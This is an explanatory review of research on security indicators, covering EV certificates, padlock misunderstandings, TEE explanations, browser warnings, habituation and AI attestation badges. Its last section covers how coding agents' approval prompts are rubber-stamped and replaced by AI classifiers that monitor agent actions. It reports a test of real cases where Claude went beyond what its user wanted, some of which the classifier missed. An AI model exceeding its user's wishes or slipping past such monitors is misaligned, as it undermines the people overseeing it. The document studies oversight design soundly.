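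The team also looked separately at the 20 most visited sites with these certificates. On one, people who could not see the name made about 14 visits each, compared with about 19 for people who could. That difference is too large to be explained by testing many sites at once, but the team did not adjust for how much each person browsed, so the reason for it is unclear.

This experiment avoids most of the criticisms made of laboratory studies, but it tested a fairly mild case in which only the name was missing. The padlock stayed, the address was correct and the sites were genuine. This resembles an attack in which a criminal copies everything except the name. A missing name might matter more if the address also looked odd. Chrome also could not record whether anyone chose a throwaway password because they felt uneasy.

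### Asking people what they saw

Surveys let Thompson and colleagues ask about things they could not safely try on real customers. A researcher had registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different state from the payments firm of that name and obtained an EV certificate for it. The only clue to such a trick is the place of registration, so the team showed 592 Americans a PayPal login page and 650 Britons an HSBC one, and varied the country code beside the company's name. Some people saw the right code, some saw none, and others saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil.

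Showing the wrong country did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 8% of the Americans and 5% of the Britons mentioned an odd code in any version. One person who spotted it wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." When people explained why they felt comfortable, many cited the padlock, the familiar brand or the design of the page, but at most 2% in any version cited the EV display. The survey had just asked them to think about whether the page was safe, so these figures probably overstate the attention the EV display would get in daily life.

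Another survey compared two designs from Apple's Safari browser, one showing the website's address in green and the other showing the company's name instead. Overall comfort did not differ. But among Americans who saw only the company's name, 13% said they felt uncomfortable because they could not see the address, compared with 4% of those who saw the green version. So some people notice when something is missing, at least when a survey asks them to inspect the page and they are used to reading the missing item.

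In the last survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page at an address that belonged to tinyurl.com. The team tried seven ways of displaying the address, most of them meant to make the real owner stand out. Across all seven, 85% of people said the site was Google, and no design made them significantly less willing to log in.

### What browsers did next

In August 2019, *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) announced that Chrome 77 would move the company's name into the panel behind the padlock. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explained that the display "does not protect users as intended". Mozilla's *Intent to Ship* announced the same move for Firefox. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* gave planned dates of 10 September for Chrome and 22 October for Firefox. It also noted that Safari had dropped the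 name a year earlier and that mobile browsers had usually not shown it. Hunt argued in *Extended Validation Certificates are Really Really Dead* that relying on people to notice when a positive sign was absent had been a bad idea from the start.

For encryption, Chrome had already added a warning so that users no longer had to notice a missing sign. From July 2018, Chrome 68 displayed the words "Not Secure" on every unencrypted page, according to DigiCert (2018), a company that sells certificates. Thompson and colleagues recommend going further, with warnings that interrupt people when a site's identity looks suspicious.

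The same approach would not have worked for the company name. A browser can tell whether a page is encrypted, but not whether a site ought to have an EV certificate. Most honest sites did not have one, so labeling every site without one would have been useless.

### An attacker who forges nothing

Users can at least inspect a forged sign for flaws. When a sign is missing, the page looks like countless others, and users can detect the problem only by remembering, every time and while thinking about something else, that a sign should be there.

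This makes fraud easy. Schechter and colleagues removed the lock in the bank experiment with software that mainly changed "https" to "http" in the links to the login page. They did not have to break any encryption, and an attacker who controlled the network could have done the same. The guardrail proof has the same weakness. Verification caught every forgery that Jin and colleagues tried, but a developer who switches off the guardrail can avoid detection by sending no proof, if nobody notices that it is missing.

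None of these experiments involved AI, so applying them to a badge under each AI answer is an inference. Suppose someone receives 20 answers a day, each with a small line saying that a guardrail ran, and one afternoon the line is missing from an answer about a medicine. The experiments suggest that most people would read the answer and carry on. The share of people who held back ranged from none of the 27 bank customers whose padlock was missing to 27% of the people whose picture was missing at the imitation bank. Those people had chosen the picture themselves and been told to stop if it was missing, so a badge is unlikely to do better.

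A badge on an AI answer also appears at a worse time. Arianezhad and colleagues found that people looked at security signs mostly when they were about to log in or share personal information. Someone reading an AI answer has already asked the question and received what they wanted, and nothing prompts them to pause.

People may be more likely to notice a badge under a chatbot's answer, because they are already reading that part of the screen. Participants in Google's surveys paid more attention to the content of a page than to the browser's frame. But the company that runs the chatbot also controls what appears under the answer.

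FlashProve's proofs arrive late and cover only short exchanges, so a provider using a similar system would often show answers without a proof, or before the proof was ready, even when nothing was wrong. Users would learn to ignore a missing badge, much as Stebila thinks they learned to ignore a missing lock.

An app could follow Chrome's example and print "not attested" under any answer that arrives without a proof. The app would have to detect that a proof was due, and its maker would have to want users to know it was missing. The company behind the dishonest version of the ALICE chatbot writes the software for its own chat window and would leave the warning out.

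## What people think a security badge guarantees

A user who notices the words "Guardrail attested" under an answer about ALICE stock may think the advice is sound, when the words mean only that a particular filter examined the text. Researchers have measured a similar misunderstanding of the browser padlock, which indicates that the connection to a website is secure, not that the people who run the site are trustworthy. More recently, they have studied what people believe about trusted execution environments (TEEs), the technology behind many attestations of AI services.

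### What the padlock meant to 1,880 people

*It builds trust with the customers* (2022), by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark of Google, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users. Participants looked at a picture of an unfamiliar but legitimate online shop and said whether they would probably go ahead with an order. At the end of the survey, they saw the browser's padlock icon again and picked from a list everything they thought it meant.

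Seventy percent of respondents correctly ticked "the connection to the website is secure" as a meaning of the padlock. But 74% ticked "the website is secure", and 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site. Only 11% chose connection security alone, while 59% chose it along with other answers and 30% did not choose it at all. The researchers count the last two groups, 89% of respondents, as having misconceptions.

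That count is strict, because some people may see no difference between a secure website and a secure connection to it, and people tend to tick extra options when several look plausible. The share who left out connection security, 30%, is a more cautious estimate of how many people misunderstand the padlock.

People make fewer errors about what a security badge means when they answer in their own words than when they choose from a list. In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), Felt, Reeder and colleagues asked 733 Chrome users what the green lock meant, just after they had visited an encrypted site. About 40% described the connection, and 36% wrote about security in general. Only about 3% wrote that the lock meant the site was trustworthy. This is partly because the respondents were mostly men under 35, and many had heard of the survey through technology news sites. The format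 probably matters too, because people may accept a false statement on a list that they would never have thought of themselves.

In the Google survey, among people who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood the icon found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. This is only a correlation, but von Zezschwitz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues on phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords. More participants clicked on phishing links or typed passwords into phishing sites when they saw signs of HTTPS.

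### What happened when the padlock disappeared

Each participant in the Google survey saw the shop with a padlock in the address bar, with a "tune" icon (sliders, commonly used for settings) or with no icon. The researchers read the participants' written reasons to see who had mentioned the padlock or its absence.

| | Padlock | Tune icon | No icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably continue with the order | 74% | 53% | 50% |
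| Mentioned the padlock or its absence | 44% | 23% | 26% |
| Would continue, among those who mentioned it | 89% | 21% | 17% |
| Would continue, among everyone else | 63% | about 63% | 61% |
| Would continue after seeing the security panel, among those who mentioned it | 94% | 78% | 78% |

Removing the padlock cut the share of willing buyers by 24 percentage points. People who did not mention the padlock were about equally willing to order in all three versions (fourth row). The figure for the tune icon can be calculated from the rows above it. Most people judged the shop by its appearance and contents. One wrote, "It looks professional enough to have adequate security."

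About a quarter of people remarked on the missing padlock, and most of them said they would not buy. In the bank experiment described earlier, all 63 customers typed in their passwords when the padlock was missing. The difference may be because the survey had just asked people to judge the shop's security, and they lost nothing by saying they would leave. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect that real shoppers think about the lock less and are more eager to complete their purchase.

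The last row of the table is the most relevant to attestations. Participants saw the panel that opens when a Chrome user clicks on the icon, with a message that the connection was secure. Among people who had remarked on the missing padlock when there was no icon, willingness to buy from a shop they knew nothing about rose from 17% to 78%. The message was accurate and gave them good reason to believe that nobody could intercept their order, but it didn't cover whether the shop would send the goods.

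The researchers think the panel is a promising place for security information because it has room for words, and they may be right that it is better than an icon. But participants were asked what the padlock meant at the end of the survey, after they had seen the panel, and still only 11% limited its meaning to the connection. On desktop computers, participants most often picked the panel's information about the site's certificate as helpful, though their comments suggested they did not understand it well.

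### Why Chrome gave up on the lock

Google had tried to solve the problem with a better icon. Felt and colleagues tested 40 icons, eight shapes in five colours, by showing people two at a time and asking which better represented a secure connection. The lock and the shield did well but no icon clearly won, so the team kept the lock, partly because many people had already learned to look for it.

The team then tested words to go beside the icon, with 6,462 people each judging one combination of icon and text. "Encrypted" describes exactly what HTTPS does to a connection, while "secure" is a much broader claim. When the green lock appeared with "encrypted", 23% of people felt not at all safe and 28% said they would leave the site. With "secure", the figures were 12% and 17%. "Secure" and "https" both did well, and the team chose "secure", which was less technical.

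This was a reasonable choice for a browser that did not want to frighten people away from properly encrypted sites. But choosing words by how safe they make people feel tends to favour wording that overstates the protection. In the same survey, when asked what could go wrong on the site, only 15% of those who saw the lock with "secure" thought that someone might try to put malware on their computer, although HTTPS does nothing to stop a website from doing that. Felt and colleagues concluded that people took the signs to be about security in general rather than the connection specifically.

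Chrome adopted the design in 2016. Two years later, Google planned to stop labelling encrypted sites "Secure", because it wanted users to expect sites to be safe unless they saw a warning. A writer at the SANS Internet Storm Center (2018), a security monitoring service, found this odd for user education, since people might be confused when they no longer saw the lock.

In May 2023, Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* announced that Chrome would replace the lock as well. One reason was that encryption had become ordinary. According to TechSpot, over 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used HTTPS, whereas in 2013 only 14% of the top million sites did. The other reason, quoted by 9to5Google, was that only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research understood the lock's precise meaning. "This misunderstanding is not harmless", Google wrote, because nearly all phishing sites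 use HTTPS and so display the lock too. Chrome replaced it with a version of the tune icon. HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*, a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, explains that people associate this icon with settings and can see that it is clickable. Unlike the lock, it does not suggest that a site is safe.

The point about phishing also applies to AI, because a developer who has found a way past a public guardrail can still obtain valid proofs that the guardrail ran. If such proofs became common, scammers would have a strong reason to display them, and the badge would no longer help people tell fraudulent chatbots from legitimate ones.

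### Explaining a TEE to people who have never heard of one

People have seen the padlock for decades, and most still cannot say what it means. TEEs have had much less exposure. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 966 American adults in two separate groups in 2024, and only about 7% already knew what a TEE was. This survey is the closest available evidence on how the public would interpret AI attestations, although it concerns the protected hardware and not a badge on an answer.

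The researchers collected 36 explanations of TEEs published by companies, news sites, academics and others. Only four mentioned attestation. The researchers used the common themes to write 12 explanations of two or three sentences each, some with technical language and some without. In the first survey, 469 people each read one explanation, along with descriptions of a medical research study and a smart-home product. Both would collect their personal data and protect it with a TEE. For some people, both projects involved AI, such as a diagnosis tool and a voice assistant. Participants said whether they would join the study or buy the product, and how safe they thought their data would be. They then marked ten statements true or false.

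People's answers were 86.5% correct on the five statements about what a TEE can do, but 71.5% on the five about its limitations.

The gap is probably more serious than it looks. The correct response to all five statements about capabilities was that the TEE would keep some outsider away from the data. Someone who believed that a TEE prevents every possible harm would therefore have scored 100% on those statements and zero on the ones about limitations. The 86.5% could reflect either an understanding of the technology or a simple assumption that it was safe, so the questions about limitations are the better test.

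Participants read that a small team would have access to the data, and 87% correctly answered that a team member could see it. Worryingly, only 57% recognised that a team member could steal the data and sell it on the dark web. The TEE keeps out people without authorisation, but many participants seem to have assumed that it also stops authorised people from misusing the data.

One statement came close to testing whether people think a TEE guarantees good AI output. Among people who read about the diagnosis tool, 18% agreed that the TEE ensured its diagnoses would always be correct. Among those who read about the voice assistant, 46% agreed that the TEE ensured the improved AI would always recognise their voice. A TEE ensures neither. There were only two options, so guessing would produce 50% agreement, and the 46% may reflect confusion more than firm belief. People may have rejected the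 diagnosis claim because they know that diagnoses are sometimes wrong, not because they understood TEEs. If so, a badge would mislead them most when the guarantee they read into it sounds plausible.

Stating a fact plainly helped people understand it. One version of the explanation added that the TEE protects data "even when other software on the computer is behaving maliciously". Of the people who read this, 88% correctly answered a question about a malicious program, compared with 74% of those who didn't read it. People did much worse when they had to work out a consequence for themselves.

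Better explanations barely changed people's willingness to take part or buy the product. Across the four scenarios, 20% to 22% said they definitely would, and about half said "maybe". None of the differences in wording had a statistically significant effect on willingness. Only one had a significant effect on how safe people felt, and only for the smart light bulb.

### When more information made some answers worse

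Participants' questions suggest why the explanations had so little effect. They wanted to know who was on the team, what would happen to their data later and whether those with access might leak it, none of which a TEE settles. Fifty-one people, about one in nine, asked how they could be sure the TEE would work as described. Attestation is meant to provide part of that assurance, so there is some public demand for evidence, even if few people know what form it would take.

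For the second survey, with 497 new participants, McCall and colleagues wrote a short FAQ that described how TEEs work, gave an example from Android phones and explained that attestation can confirm that a TEE and the code inside it are "configured properly". One group had to stay on the FAQ page for at least a minute, another could choose whether to open it, and a third did not get it. Of those who had the choice, 77% opened at least one answer. They were paid to answer questions on the subject, so this figure is a poor guide to how many chatbot users would click on a badge.

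People learned from the FAQ that it is possible to tell whether a TEE is correctly configured. Without the FAQ, 36% knew this, compared with 72% of those who had to read it and 68% of those who could open it. But the FAQ seems to have made people worse at recognising what the TEE could not do. Without it, 70% realised that a team member could steal and sell their data, compared with 60% of those who had to read it and 55% of those who could open it. This drop was statistically significant in only one of the four scenarios, so the effect is uncertain. If it is real, an accurate account of attestation encouraged some people to trust employees whom attestation does not cover.

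The second survey also asked which parts of the scenario made people feel that their data was safe, and information about TEEs seemed to affect their answers. Among people who had received either an explanation or the FAQ, 80% said that the use of a TEE made them feel definitely or somewhat safe, compared with 52% of people who had received neither. The group without information was probably only about 40 people, judging by the number of conditions, and they were rating an unfamiliar term with no explanation. One of them asked, "What is a TEE??" The information did not increase confidence in the people or organisations handling the data, and it did not make participants significantly more willing to take part or buy.

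Some people reacted badly to the wording. One did not trust that the information would be secure, "especially with the words 'trusted environment'". Five people were worried to read in the FAQ that researchers were still working on ways to make sure that software in a TEE behaves as expected. "Sounds like there are still bugs", one wrote. That reader had understood the limitation correctly and felt less safe as a result. Reactions like this give companies a commercial reason to leave such statements out.

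McCall and colleagues conclude that decisions about TEEs are best left to experts. They still see value in explaining the technology to users for transparency, but doubt that users should have to understand how it works.

### People cared who had reviewed the system

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports more hopeful results from an experiment on confidential computing, the industry's term for processing data inside TEEs. The researchers recruited 817 people from several parts of the world and analysed the answers of 758. Participants watched a video about the technology and then rated six imaginary virtual assistants that each needed a different type of personal data. Each assistant came with a sentence explaining who had reviewed the underlying system: the developer's own experts, outside experts chosen or authorised by the developer,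 members of the wider software community, or nobody.

People were least comfortable with systems that nobody had reviewed. Those who watched a short, simple video were on average most comfortable with the chosen outside experts. Those who watched a longer, more detailed video preferred the wider community, and three-quarters of them rated it above the chosen experts. For financial data, both groups ranked these two kinds of reviewer in the opposite order. In written comments, many people said a company's own staff could not be impartial.

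The short video said that reviewers do not see users' personal data, and a question afterwards tested this point, but 18% of participants still believed that reviewers could see or tamper with it. Some thought that publishing the code would expose their data to everyone. With the longer version, the 18% figure fell to 6%, and the share who wrongly believed that only the chosen outside reviewers were real experts, or that they had better access, fell from 11% to zero.

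These improvements call for some caution. The percentages seem to come from written comments, only 286 of which contained enough reasoning to classify. The researchers designed the longer version after seeing the results of the shorter one, so they did not randomly assign people to the two. They also changed several things at once, any of which could have produced the gains. They made the video about a minute longer and covered the technology's weaknesses in it, revised the description of the outside experts to remove "exclusive access", and replaced three true-or-false questions with ten multiple-choice ones.

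### Why the two studies differ

The main difference is what the researchers varied. McCall and colleagues changed how they described a TEE, but the protection was the same for everyone, and people had little reason to change their minds about a medical study because of a better-written description. The transparency study varied a fact about the system, namely whether outsiders had examined it, which people can sensibly care about even if they have no idea how the hardware works.

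The studies also measured attitudes differently. Participants in the transparency study rated several apps one after another on a scale from 0 to 100, so they could easily compare them and record a slight preference. McCall and colleagues gave each person one version of the explanation and a choice of three levels of willingness, so a small change in attitude might not have shown up. They also asked about joining a study or buying a device, which depends on much more than data security.

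The results on misunderstanding are easier to reconcile, because in both cases people mostly learned what they were told directly and were poor at inferring what the technology does not cover. The longer video repeated that reviewers cannot see user data, and the questions afterwards made people think about it again. The FAQ about TEEs contained no reminder that authorised people could still misuse the data. A badge would need to state its limits explicitly, and perhaps more than once.

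Both studies also left out verification, which is the purpose of attestation. They presented the system's use of a TEE as a fact, so participants never had to ask whether it was true, and nobody examined a signature or compared a measurement. The people who preferred outside review were reacting to a sentence about reviewers, and would probably have felt just as comfortable if the sentence had been false.

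### How a narrow proof becomes a broad promise

None of these studies tested a badge on an AI answer, but there is reason to expect people to read at least as much into one as they wrongly read into the padlock. Unlike the padlock, a line such as "Guardrail attested" sits directly under a piece of advice, so a reader could easily take it as a comment on that advice. Words like "guardrail" and "safety" also suggest protection from harm, even to a reader who doesn't know what was checked.

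Suppose the person on Telegram asks whether to put $20,000 into a new token, and the bot recommends the investment and attaches a valid proof that Llama Guard 3 ran. The proof is accurate, but Llama Guard 3 looks for unsafe content such as threats or instructions for crimes, so poor financial advice written in polite language could pass. The shoppers in the Google survey were in a similar position. They had asked whether to trust a shop, learned that the connection was secure, and in most cases decided to buy.

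A more honest badge might read "Llama Guard 3 found no unsafe content. It does not check facts or financial advice." The experiments offer some support for naming the limits, but the version that worked used a video and a quiz, and none of these studies tested a single line. A company also might not want to show such a badge. If it compared several labels and kept the one that made customers most comfortable, it would probably choose something closer to "Secure".

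A user who overlooks the badge is no worse off than before there was one, but a user who takes it as a promise may follow advice that they would otherwise have questioned. If a company makes its badge more prominent without making it clearer, some users who would have overlooked it could take it as a promise instead.

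## What people do when a check fails or a prompt keeps returning

When a check fails, an app can cover the screen with a warning and make the user decide what to do next, instead of just leaving out a badge. Browsers have long done this when a website's certificate fails a check, and people react to these warnings far more often than to a missing padlock. How often they react depends heavily on the warning's design and on how many false alarms they have seen. AI companies have run into the same problem with coding agents, whose users approve nearly every action they are asked about.

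### Certificate warnings in the laboratory and in real browsers

A browser shows a certificate warning when it cannot confirm that it has reached the site the user asked for. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate. The browser usually can't distinguish between these cases, so it lets the user decide whether to continue.

For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues surveyed 409 people online about the warnings in three browsers, and fewer than half said they would continue to the website. The researchers then watched 100 people encounter certificate warnings while looking up information in a laboratory. At their bank's website, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, whose warning took more effort to dismiss. At a university library's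 website, where people had less to lose, the figures were only slightly higher, at 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3.

People evidently predict their own caution badly, but being in a laboratory also makes them less cautious than usual. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) cites a repeat of the experiment with a more representative group, in which 72% to 80% clicked through. More than 40% of them said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In the bank experiment described earlier, only 36% of the people using their own accounts clicked through the final warning.

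Akhawe and Felt therefore counted what people did at home and at work. They used statistics that Firefox and Chrome send to their makers if the user agrees, which covered more than 25 million warnings over about two months of 2013. Some warnings were about certificates, and others were about sites that Google had listed as spreading malware or stealing passwords. The table gives the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to proceed.

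| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning. The Firefox figure for certificate warnings is the least reliable because it comes from about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing an early version of the browser, while the Chrome figure comes from 16.7 million warnings.

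One of several causes of the 37-point gap between the browsers on certificate warnings is how the warnings were counted. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site but continues to a second faulty site on nine visits. Firefox would show that person two warnings, for a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten, for a rate of 90%. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some sensitive sites, such as PayPal. Its figures therefore left out the warnings that people were probably most inclined to obey, which could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

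When Google later ran a version of Firefox's warning inside Chrome, the share of people who turned back rose to 44%. The researchers concluded that design explained between a third and a half of the difference in behaviour between Chrome and Firefox users.

Most people decided quickly. Of the Chrome users who clicked through a warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, and 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Some people did read the main text, because click-through rates varied with the problem Chrome named in the first paragraph. Users clicked through 82% of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer but 57% of warnings about an expired certificate. If an AI app put the reason for a failed check behind a "details" link, nearly everyone would decide without seeing it.

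### Getting people to stop without getting them to understand

After these results, Google redesigned Chrome's warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wanted people to understand the danger, or at least to turn back if they didn't. They measured how often people turned back by adherence, the share of warnings at which people did not proceed.

The old warning began "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and continued with a dense paragraph about operating systems and security credentials. The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and had a single sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. On a standard readability formula, the old text scored at an eleventh-grade level and the new text between the sixth and seventh grades.

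To test comprehension, the team collected 7,537 answers from people who each had to answer a question before reading a web page. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, and the other option was that the computer might get malware. The share who answered correctly was 37.7% with the old text and 49.2% with the new text, which is about what guessing would produce. Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on Bank of America's site. Only 18% picked bank statements, with either text. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

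The team then showed four versions of the warning to users of Chrome's test releases for a month.

| Version | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout, grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new layout, yellow background | 53.3% |

Better wording alone raised adherence by about one percentage point, and the new layout added 26. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

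The new layout mainly changed how the choice was presented. The button for leaving was bright blue, while the link for proceeding was small and grey and appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, meaning that a person can see which option the browser recommends without reading anything. They introduced the coloured button and the hidden link together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They cite earlier tests in which extra steps raised adherence by 2 to 15 points, so the hidden link probably accounts for some but not all of the improvement.

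Extra steps seem to have limited effect once a person has made a choice. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to dismiss, and Akhawe and Felt found that about 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. In their view, people make one decision when the warning appears and then carry it out. If so, a designer has a second or two to influence that decision.

Interrupting people at all may matter more than any of these details. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment by Egelman and colleagues, who sent fake shopping emails to 60 people and recorded who gave information to the fraudulent sites. Internet Explorer's passive phishing warning failed to protect 90% of the people who saw it, while its warning that blocked the page failed to protect 45%. Firefox's blocking warning protected everyone. These are large differences, although the groups were small.

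The surest way to stop people from clicking through a warning is to give them no way to do it. In 2013, a fifth of Chrome's certificate warnings had no override. But when such a warning is mistaken, it locks people out of a site they need, and they may find another way in. Some participants in the *Crying Wolf* laboratory study found Firefox 3's warning so hard to get past that they asked to switch browsers.

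Felt and colleagues were disappointed with their result because they cared more about whether users understood the warnings than whether they obeyed them. Obeying a warning without understanding it works well for the user as long as the browser is right. The study's figures can't show how often the browser was right, because Chrome did not record which warnings came from real attacks.

### One attack among ten thousand warnings

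Most certificate warnings probably have innocent causes. Felt's slide presentation *Improving SSL warnings* lists several: a wrong computer clock, antivirus software that inspects web traffic, a school or employer's network, and a public Wi-Fi login page. The first goal it lists is to "warn only when under attack".

Suppose a browser displays a million certificate warnings in a week, of which 100 come from real attacks and the rest from configuration errors. A user who dismisses every warning without reading it will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000. Felt and colleagues report that most Chrome users see at most one certificate warning a month. A user who sees one a month would, in this example, meet a real attack about once every 833 years.

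Chrome's redesign raised adherence to its warnings from 37% to 62%. At those rates, 62 of the 100 people under attack turn back instead of 37, so the new design protects 25 more people. It also turns away about 250,000 more people whose connections were safe. The design has both effects because people who don't understand a warning have no good way to obey only the real ones.

Removing false alarms doesn't have this drawback. If website owners and browser makers fixed 99% of the configuration errors, about 10,000 false warnings would remain alongside the 100 real ones. Roughly one warning in a hundred would then be real, so reading them would be a much better use of a user's time. Until then, ignoring warnings may be fairly sensible, as the security researcher Cormac Herley has argued about security advice in general.

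Averages like these also obscure the people for whom the warning matters most. Felt and colleagues mention that Syrian internet users saw certificate warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked connections to Facebook. During such an attack, a large share of the warnings on one network could indicate a real threat, even if hardly any do worldwide.

*A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) notes that once a user has judged a warning to be a false alarm, showing it again adds no security and reduces their trust in the browser. But if the browser remembers the user's decision forever, one mistake becomes permanent. Eight major browsers had four different policies on how long to remember, and a large field experiment comparing six policies found substantial differences between them.

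People also judge a warning by what they already think of the site. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues examined why Chrome users ignored about a fifth of malware warnings in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, and found that people consistently heeded warnings about sites they had never visited. This is reasonable up to a point, because a site that was safe yesterday is usually safe today. But when a criminal breaks into a familiar site, its regular visitors are the least likely to believe the warning. Similarly, someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year would probably assume that a failed check was a glitch.

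*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin, Egelman, Reeder and others, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment a real warning appeared, so people were responding outside an artificial laboratory and did not have to remember a decision made days earlier. They gave many reasons for obeying the warning or proceeding past it, and the reasons varied with the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as people having grown used to warnings, and concluded that designers would have to correct many smaller misunderstandings. However, people can only report the reasons they are aware of, and they grow used to warnings largely without noticing.

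### How attention wears off

Habituation is the decline in a person's attention to a signal they see repeatedly. The brain responds less to things that look like what it remembers. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, to study habituation to security warnings. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015), activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance.

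Brain activity can fall without people becoming less cautious, because recognising a familiar picture takes less work than making sense of a new one. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore combined a longer brain-scanning study with a test of behaviour.

Fifteen people were scanned at the same time each day for five days. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. An eye tracker counted how often their eyes came to rest on each image, and the average fell from 9.1 times on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

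The three-week behavioural test is more informative. The researchers analysed data from 102 students, who installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own Android phones. The apps came from an online store that the researchers secretly ran, which displayed each app's requested permissions before download. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on this list and knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

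In a three-week study of app permission warnings, students at first rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, students who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55%, while those who saw colours, symbols and animations that changed at random still rejected 76%. On average, the students saw fewer than five warnings a day.

They still cared about the four forbidden permissions, rating their concern at 6 out of 7 in a survey at the end. Some may have become careless because nothing bad had happened to their phones, or because rejecting an app meant having to find another. But those explanations apply equally to both groups, and the 21-point difference between the groups came only from the warning's appearance. Fading attention therefore seems to explain a large part of the decline. The remaining drop in the second group, from 87% to 76%, could come from either fading attention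 or carelessness.

How often people saw warnings probably explains most of the apparent conflict between these results and the survey of 6,000 browser users. Chrome users typically see a certificate warning once a month or less, while the students saw several warnings every weekday. Chrome users' adherence hardly changed in the months after the redesign. In a Mechanical Turk experiment included in a review by Vance and colleagues, displaying a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third.

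Varying the design of a warning is therefore worth trying when the message has to appear often. But people who are used to security messages that look different every time might be easier to fool with a fake one, a risk these experiments did not measure. Varying the design also does not reduce false alarms, which still waste the time of users who read them carefully.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

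People now get far more practice at dismissing prompts from coding agents than they did from browsers. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, where a bad command can delete files or publish secrets. In its original default mode, Claude Code asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

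A high approval rate is weak evidence about whether people read the prompts. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

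The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, such as by working faster. Even the early rate is very low, so session length can't be the main reason refusals were rare. The testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts. They also had less reason to care than most users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects.

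Users objected much more often when Claude presented a plan for a task, rejecting 39% of the plans. Users are likely to have opinions about a plan, and a rejection may only mean that they wanted the work done differently. Still, the contrast suggests that the same people do pay attention when a question is about what they want.

Like the people who asked to switch browsers, many users had found ways to remove the approval prompts instead of putting up with them. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped approvals entirely.

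The companies responded by taking most of the decisions away from users. OpenAI did this in April 2026 with a feature for its coding agent, Codex. A separate AI agent approves or denies actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work freely (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). With the feature on, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

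Anthropic made its own version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's proposed actions and sorts them into safe and dangerous ones. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. It did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

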